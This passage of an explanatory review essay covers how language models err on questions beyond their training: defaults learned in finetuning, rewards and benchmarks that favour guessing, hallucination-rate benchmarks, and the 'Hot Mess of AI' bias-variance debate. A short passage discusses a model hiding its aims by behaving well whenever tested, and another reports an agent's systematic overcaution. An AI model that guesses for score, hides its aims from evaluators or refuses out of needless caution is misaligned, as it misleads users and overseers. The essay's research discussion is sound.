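Expecting a trick may also be reasonable, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle is one, and a user who types "four fish" may have misremembered the original. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are still responding to the form of the question without checking whether its content calls for a trick. That reply is convincing for the fish riddle, where the stock answer contradicts a number in the question.

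Errors at the edge of what a model learned in training also occur on ordinary questions that were not designed to trick it. In answering a question about workplace health, Llama 3.1 70B applied older American limits to a worker's blood lead level instead of the new European one.

### Do better models stop making them?

There is some evidence that these errors will disappear as models improve, but many remain. On the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59.7% and its older GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Of the 149 puzzles, o3 alone solved 48 and GPT-4o alone solved three. The reasoning o3 does before answering probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two models differ in other ways too. Both models failed on 57 puzzles, even though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on the original puzzles.

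Results on other trick questions have improved further since then. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including some trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have now crossed out their claim that people outperform every model tested.

But edge errors do not decline steadily as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 got 35% of the altered riddles right, compared with 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A larger model memorises more, so it has more stock answers that can mislead it. None of the models used a thinking mode, and using one might have narrowed the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% right, so a model can memorise the riddles and still notice when one has changed.

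The models in the riddle study date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably make fewer of these errors. But a model's high score on familiar questions is poor evidence that it avoids these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on the real riddles and lowest on the altered ones.

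## What does a model say when it has nothing to draw on?

When a question lies entirely beyond a model's knowledge, the model tends to give a default response that suits the type of question but doesn't depend on the particular question. Training determines whether this default is an invented answer or "I don't know", so two models that know the same facts can make very different errors about the facts they lack.

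### Strange inputs push neural networks towards one answer

Language models are neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a neural network's predictions often drift towards a single constant answer. That answer is close to the best one the network could give without seeing the input. Researchers had usually expected networks to behave erratically on such inputs.

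Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits from upright images, and all ten digits are equally common. If it had to answer without looking, its best prediction would be a 10% probability for each digit. When the researchers showed a digit-reading network a 6 and rotated it further and further, the predictions moved towards the best constant answer. They define that answer, *c*, as the prediction *f* with the lowest average loss over the training data:

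*c* = arg min over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

The *y*ᵢ are the *N* correct answers in the training data, and the loss *L* measures how far a prediction is from a correct answer. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so *c* is the same for all of them.

The researchers found this drift in eight datasets, most of them collections of images. To explain it, they looked inside two image networks. Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by its weights and adds numbers called biases, which are the same for every input. Strange inputs matched the weights poorly, so their signal shrank from layer to layer, and by the last layers the biases determined most of the output. On their own, the biases produced something close to the best constant answer.

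Some of the networks predicted a value together with its uncertainty, and for strange inputs the predicted uncertainty grew. This counts against a simpler explanation, that all the output numbers shrink towards zero, which can look like an even spread. The pattern has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to fool a network.

### Where a language model's default comes from

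A language model learns a great deal in pretraining, before developers finetune it to answer questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the model's default response when it has nothing to draw on therefore comes from the finetuning questions whose answers it did not know.

In finetuning, a model sees questions with target answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. If it already knows an answer from pretraining, it can learn to connect the question with that knowledge. If it doesn't, nothing in the question points to the answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The default guess is the distribution of answers that does this best:

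*P*(default) = arg min over *P*(*y*) of Σ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples

Here *s*ᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for example *i*. The formula is nearly the same as the one for the best constant answer, but the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples.

Suppose the unfamiliar examples are multiple-choice questions, and the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half. The loss on each question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right letter. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 per question. If it learns to give 50% to B and 50% to C, the loss falls by half, to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, even though the model hasn't learned the answer to any of the questions.

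To test the idea, Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each question was to their model, Llama 2 7B, by giving the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question and scoring how badly it did. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the unfamiliarity score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right letter. For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, they collected 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones, so the score ran from 0 to 12.

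This score measures what a model can produce, so some of the "unfamiliar" questions are probably ones whose answers the model learned but failed to recall. Calculating it also requires the right answer, so nobody can use it on open questions.

On MMLU, the researchers finetuned two copies of the model on different data. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards an even spread over all four letters and the second towards 50% B and 50% C.

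Kang and colleagues finetuned models on three sets of TriviaQA data. When every finetuning example had its correct answer as the target, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their target, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and the model trained on it did not abstain more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So whether a model learns to abstain on unfamiliar questions depends more on which examples have "I don't know" as their target than on how many do.

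These experiments are strong evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the finetuning targets and kept the other training details fixed. They also imply that finetuning a model on correct answers can train it to give false ones. If the model hasn't already learned an answer, the example trains it to respond to questions of that kind with something specific and plausible. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews related evidence that models learn new facts slowly in finetuning and, once they have learned them, may hallucinate more about facts they learned before finetuning.

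A default that comes from training would also explain why models differ so much on questions about events after their training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always declined to answer them, while GPT-OSS-120B mostly guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal, which a familiar name can switch off, may also come from training. Neither case tests the idea, because outsiders can't see what answers developers trained these models to give to unfamiliar questions.

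### Most unfamiliar questions are partly familiar

Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and Kang and colleagues finetuned each copy for one narrow task. They acknowledge that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, while many real questions are partly familiar.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Adam Kalai asked three chatbots for the title of his own dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT gave the right university, but the wrong year, 2002, and a title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek gave a title about interactive machine learning, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, at MIT in 2007. All three titles are wrong but suit a researcher in Kalai's field. The models seem to have used what they knew about him and filled in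 the rest with what is typical of such dissertations, rather than making a default guess that ignored his name.

Some newer evidence suggests that a concept's unfamiliarity matters more than the reason for it. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones. This fits the idea of a shared default, since in both cases a model has little or nothing stored that is relevant to the question.

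### When rewards favour guessing

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The default guess is then the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving the MMLU questions a fifth option, E, for declining to answer. They used two sets of rewards, both of which gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining earned −3 in one set and 0 in the other.

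A model that knows nothing about a question with four possible answers has a 25% chance of guessing right. Its average reward for guessing is:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

If abstaining earns −3, guessing is better. If abstaining earns 0, it is better to abstain.

The same reasoning applies when the model has partial knowledge. If its best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores an average of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if *p* is greater than 0.6. If abstaining scores −3 instead, the model should answer every question it has any chance of getting right.

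Kang and colleagues' models behaved as the calculation predicts. Both favoured the right letter on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the model that lost nothing increasingly abstained. The researchers got the same result on TriviaQA, where a model abstained by writing "I don't know". A blind guess at an open-ended trivia question is almost never right, but its average score is still slightly better than the −3 for abstaining.

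The rewards favour following the 60% threshold, but a model won't necessarily do so. To follow it, a model must be able to estimate its own chance of being right.

### Reward models have defaults too

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score the first model's answers. A reward model can also be given questions beyond its knowledge, and Kang and colleagues found that it then gives a default score.

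Researchers trained two reward models to give correct answers a score of 1 and false answers a score of 0. For both models, half of the answers to familiar training questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar training questions were all correct for the first model and all false for the second. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's scores drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answers were right. Other automated checkers may have the same weakness.

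A reward model does more damage when its default score for unfamiliar claims is high than when it is low. Suppose a model writes a biography of someone obscure and invents a birthplace. A reward model whose training didn't cover this person can't detect that the birthplace is false. A high default score rewards the invention, so the first model learns to invent more. With a low default, the first model learns to leave out such details. It may also leave out some true ones, but that is a smaller loss than teaching it to invent.

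Kang and colleagues therefore built what they call a conservative reward model, which gives low scores by default. They had Llama 2 7B write texts, labelled these with an automatic fact-checker, and used the labelled texts to train a reward model that also started from Llama 2 7B. Because both models lacked the same knowledge, the texts contained mostly false statements on topics unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned to give unfamiliar material low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which got many facts right that Llama did not know. The table shows the average share of true statements in the texts that each finished model wrote.

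| How the model learned to write | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finetuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Also reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Also reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Compared with finetuning alone, training with the conservative reward model led to at least as many true statements and far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come only from writing less. But the texts became vaguer on unfamiliar topics. For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained with finetuning alone wrote about a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. That is still partly wrong, because the show was not a series of short films, but it contains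 much less invention.

### Why birthdays force errors

Kang and colleagues explain what answers a model learns to give to questions beyond its knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why a model that has only been pretrained must get some of those questions wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

A model that has never seen the plural of a rare English noun can usually work it out, because most plurals follow a pattern. Birthdays don't, so if the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model that must answer can only guess a date, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

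Kalai asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates show how a default guess can be both cautious and misleading. A model that spreads its probability over many dates is highly uncertain, like the digit network that gives every digit 10%. But a chatbot's reply contains only one of those dates, so the user can't see that uncertainty.

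The share of questions that concern unseen birthdays is hard to measure directly, because nobody has a list of what the training text leaves out. The lower bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore relies on facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one birthday statement at random from that text, the chance that the remaining text doesn't mention that birthday equals the share of birthday statements that appear only once. About the same share of further birthday statements from the same source should therefore be new to the model. The argument works even if the model memorises every birthday it sees, because the estimate concerns only birthdays it never saw.

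The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are facts seen exactly once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 0.2 and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about 0.005 each, so the error rate is at least 0.19 − *δ*. The paper also proves that a model can get its error rate down to about *s*, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate that a model with a small *δ* can reach.

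The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model whose probabilities don't match the training text can lower its loss by adjusting them. A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about every unfamiliar name. But that answer is rare in the training text, so the model's probabilities would no longer match the text, *δ* would be large, and the formula would no longer imply that the model must make errors.

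Hallucinations are therefore inevitable only for models that are well calibrated after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the counterexample of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor chatbot, but it would never state a falsehood. The theory also treats facts as completely random, like birthdays. Many real questions contain clues to the answer, as Kalai's name did when he asked about his dissertation, so the formula does not predict how often a model will get them wrong.

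### Tests that reward guessing

If finetuning can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why finished models still guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the guessing to the tests that developers want their models to do well on. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess can't lower the score and might raise it, so a model should never abstain, however unlikely its guess is to be right.

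Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 70 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and gets about 7.5 more right, so it scores 77.5 and ranks higher despite giving about 22.5 wrong answers. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 55.

The paper looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

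The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in each test's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 90% and 1.5 points at 60%, which is the same ratio of penalty to reward as Kang and colleagues' −3 and +2. Without a stated target, a model has no information about the penalty, which determines whether cautious or bold answering scores higher.

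The claim that tests are to blame is plausible, but the paper supports it with a mathematical argument and a survey of scoring rules, without comparing models trained under different rules. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments partly provide that comparison, since changing only the reward for abstaining made a model that had been guessing abstain instead.

### Knowledge and willingness to guess vary separately

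Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the models have no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

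Another language model then sorts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

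This formula leaves out correct answers, so a hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model gets 20 right and 40 wrong and declines 40, so its rate is 50%, but its users see four times as many false answers. The share of all questions that end in a wrong answer is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

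The last column of the table does this for two pairs of models on the first version of the benchmark. The Gemini accuracy figures come from Artificial Analysis. For the Gemini hallucination rates, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 88% for the older model, and its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points. The Claude figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

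| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro but guessed far less. Claude Fable 5.1 knew slightly more than Claude Fable 5 but also guessed more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed less than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a hallucination rate of 51% compared with 92%, while its accuracy was only 4 points higher. Knowledge and willingness to guess can evidently change independently, and between some versions willingness to guess changes much more.

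The two measures are partly linked. A guess is sometimes right, so guessing raises accuracy a little, and a cautious model may decline questions it would have answered correctly. Lucky guesses should be rare here, though, because the answers are exact names, dates and numbers.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, leaving 3,000. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It scores 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered about 22% incorrectly,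 so Carbon scores higher because it guesses less, even though it gets fewer questions right.

The net score subtracts a chosen penalty of one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital might want a much higher threshold, and with a penalty of 9 points Carbon's lead would be far larger. The hallucination rate has a different weakness, because a model can reach 0% by declining every question. Such a model would have a net score of 0. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, so, as they note, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth.

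Some of the incentives have changed since then. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. A developer who wants to rank high now gains something by training a model to abstain, but still gains more by raising its accuracy.

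## Do errors become more random or more systematic as tasks get harder?

The longer a task takes a model to work through, the more its errors tend to vary from one attempt to the next. This finding is fairly consistent, but long tasks are not necessarily unfamiliar ones. The variation matters because asking again often exposes a random error, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, while a systematic error recurs in the same form and a user may take the repetition as confirmation.

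### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of repeated answers into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as the fraction of the total error that comes from variance:

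incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues measured variance by keeping each model fixed and asking it the same question repeatedly, whereas the usual textbook method is to train a model several times.

For a question with four options, each answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer of B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and its squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that picks all four options equally often has an average answer of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so its squared bias is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each answer's squared distance from that average is also 0.75, so the variance is 0.75 and the incoherence is 0.5. The table gives the result for this and four other made-up models.

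| Answers over many attempts (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B half the time, C half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Always "25% for each option" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest incoherence in the table. When a model only chooses between the right option and one wrong one, its incoherence on that question equals its chance of being right. A value near 1 therefore indicates occasional slips rather than ignorance. The last model is as uncertain as the one that guesses evenly, but its incoherence is 0 because it gives the same uncertain answer every time.

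The main measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* replaces squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and penalises confident wrong answers much more heavily. Always choosing B still gives an incoherence of 0, but guessing evenly among the four letters gives about 0.93 instead of 0.5. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both measures, so the choice does not affect their main conclusions. But a single incoherence figure is hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the answer format. In the main results, the researchers asked the commercial models to give each option a probability, so these models could show uncertainty without changing their answer.

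### Longer reasoning goes with more random errors

The study, from the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general questions from MMLU, and questions about topics such as being switched off. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, trying to fix bugs in real software. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

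Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took. They call this link with length their most robust finding. The Qwen3 models showed nearly the same rise on GPQA at every size, although the larger ones got more questions right. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

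Reasoning length is only a rough guide to difficulty. In GPQA, it had little relation to the difficulty labels people gave the questions. But different models tended to reason longest about the same questions and got fewer of those right, so length does seem to track what is difficult for a model.

On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed. Incoherence on a test is 0.5 for an agent that fails it half the time and 0 for one that always fails it. Because this scoring ignores why an attempt failed, an agent that fails the same test in thirty different ways counts as perfectly systematic, so the measure can understate how much the agent's work varies.

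### Does long reasoning cause the randomness?

Harder questions could make models both reason longer and answer less consistently, without either causing the other. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with reasoning longer than the median and those with shorter reasoning. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct.

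This comparison doesn't show why longer answers come with more scatter. One critic of the study suggested that a long argument can plausibly support more of the options than a short one can. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering. Uncertainty between two options might also cause a model to write more.

Another test deliberately varied the reasoning budget, which users can set to control how much a model may think before it answers. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly reduced incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused random errors, a larger budget should have increased them. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets models backtrack and correct themselves, though companies don't publish how these budgets work. The results fit better with long reasoning being a symptom of uncertainty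 than its cause. An attempt that runs unusually long for its question is a sign that the next attempt may end differently.

Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same.

For the evenly guessing model in the table, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.09 and the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.11. The averaged answer would be close to "25% for each option", which reflects the model's uncertainty better than a single confident letter but contains no more knowledge. Averaging is also often impractical for agents, because many actions in the real world can't be undone and retried.

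### Do larger models make more random errors?

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but the mix of random and systematic errors changes differently on easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. They measured incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance (random error) rather than bias (systematic error). As the models grew, incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. The results differed because bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

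*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) found the opposite trend on short factual questions, where the remaining errors became more systematic as models grew. The study tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and school-level science. For each wrong answer, it asked the question another 15 times with some randomness, and counted the error as self-consistent only if all the answers meant the same thing. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, much as systematic errors did on the easy MMLU questions.

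Errors copied from the training text could explain part of this, since a larger model may learn a popular misconception more firmly. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions as a possible cause but did not test this explanation. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key could produce the same pattern. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time will be scored as consistently wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors as the model makes fewer real ones.

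The clearest rise in incoherence with size comes from a much simpler experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional version of a bowl:

*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point, and *A* sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. Each network learned to write the next step as a string of digits. It then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

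That conclusion may hold for these networks, but the variance here is not the same quantity as in the question-answering tests. The networks always produced the most likely next digit, so their output was the same every time they began from the same starting point. The variance therefore comes from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem. A network could still count as incoherent even if it made the same mistake every time from a given starting point.

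The study's remaining evidence about intelligence comes from a survey. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed in a blog post that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. But the second group judged how well each entity's behaviour fits a single goal, not whether its wrong answers vary.

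### Is "incoherence" the right word?

Hägele and colleagues concluded from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the experiments do not support this conclusion. Much of the dispute is about the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests muddled or self-defeating behaviour.

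*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its incoherence is close to 1, but it makes hardly any errors and could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would have an incoherence of 0.

One of the study's co-authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model in the example would still be safer than one with mostly systematic errors, because it would not pursue the same wrong goal each time. The exception is a bad goal that developers accidentally trained into the model, which would produce systematic errors.

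RobertM also argued that the paper overstated the effect of model size, since in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. But those two are the survey and the optimizer networks, and the third, which used actual language models, gave mixed results. Sohl-Dickstein's narrower claim, that making models larger does not consistently make their errors more systematic, has better support.

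### Lack of ability and lack of intent

*The Hot Mess of AI* treats bias as a sign of a misaligned system, one that consistently pursues the wrong outcome. RobertM objected that a model can also be consistently wrong because it can't do better. The small optimizer networks that missed the lowest point, for example, were not pursuing a different one.

Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction between a lack of ability and a tendency to behave in a certain way unclear, because the first can cause the second. He also expects measured trends in the random and systematic parts of the error to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

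RobertM's distinction matters for any conclusion about goals, because a model may choose the same wrong option thirty times without pursuing a goal. It may have learned a misconception, or that option may be its default guess. The distinction matters less for errors of knowledge, where the measure only has to show whether an error will recur.

The two also disagreed about a model that hides its aims. RobertM wrote that the paper basically rules out this possibility by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But if the model behaves well whenever researchers test it, they can't detect its hidden aims from its bias or variance.

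Whether errors look random also depends on what researchers record. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined a card-playing agent that ran on Anthropic's Haiku and had to compare its estimated chances with a threshold. About 38% of its errors came from bad estimates, 33% came from decisions that did not follow from the rule it had just stated, and 29% were borderline cases. But nearly all the errors showed a bias towards too much caution. Researchers who recorded only the causes would miss this bias, and the agent would look erratic to them.

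### What repeated runs of newer agents show

Tests that run newer agents several times on the same task also find a good deal of random failure. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, so at least three quarters of its failed runs were on scenarios it could sometimes pass. The researchers had picked a mid-range model to bring out this variation.

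*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also used repeated runs. Of the 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time. However, the reported pass rates imply that about nine in ten failed runs were on tasks that were never passed. The two tests suggest that agents fail at random on tasks near the limit of their ability and fail every time on tasks well beyond it. If so, randomness would rise with difficulty and then fall again. Similarly, the variance of the smallest optimizer networks stopped growing once they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck.

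The best recent models also differ widely in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested each coding agent five times on each task in unfamiliar codebases. The last column of the table shows the typical standard deviation of each model's score across runs of the same task.

| | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Variation within a task |
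| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 7.3 points |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned full credit about equally often, but Opus 5.5 succeeded on more tasks, while GPT-6 Astra repeated its successes more reliably. Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied even more between attempts at the same task, by 16.9 points, but its overall benchmark score was the most stable of any model's because these differences cancelled out. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will get similar results when it repeats a task.

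### Difficulty is not novelty

None of these studies shows whether errors become more random when a question goes beyond what a model has learned, because difficulty is not the same as novelty. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard but familiar, while naming the winner of yesterday's election requires no reasoning but is new to the model. Many of the MMLU questions have probably been in training data for years. The unfamiliar codebases in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come closer to testing novelty, but those tasks are also long and difficult, which makes the effect of novelty hard to isolate.

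A default guess can produce random or systematic errors. A model whose default is spread over many birthdays will give different dates on repeated attempts, while one that defaults to a single letter or stock phrase will make the same error every time. Kang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to split its answers to unfamiliar questions between B and C. Its errors fall between the two extremes, with an incoherence of 0.25 when the correct answer is A and the model picks one letter at a time. A chatbot set to always give its most likely answer will repeat one birthday, even if that date is only slightly more likely than the others.

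An experiment could separate the effects of difficulty and novelty by changing one at a time. Researchers could write documents about an invented country and train one copy of a model on them, while training a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. Both copies would then answer short questions, such as the name of the country's capital, and long ones, such as how much tax a merchant owes under several of its laws. Comparing the two copies' errors would show the effect of novelty, and comparing errors on short and long questions would show the effect of difficulty. Slocum and colleagues have shown that training on invented documents can teach a model the claims in them.

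The copy without the documents would get more answers wrong, and that alone would change its incoherence. One way to adjust for this, from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), is to divide the variance of the outcomes by the largest variance possible at the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One has an 80% chance of passing each task, while the other always passes 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. The adjusted variance is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

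A simpler measure would count how often two wrong answers to the same question agree. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random agree a third of the time, and systematic ones always agree. This figure does not depend directly on how often the model is wrong. Both copies would need the same answer format and sampling settings, because changing either can make errors from the same lack of knowledge look random or systematic.

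## How do models fail on unsolved problems whose answers can be checked?

Models often fail on unsolved problems by giving false answers that look right. A reliable check can filter these out, but it still accepts answers that correctly solve a different problem from the one intended. Models also solve some of these problems, so a question that goes beyond what a model learned in training can still be within its ability.

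### New answers from known methods

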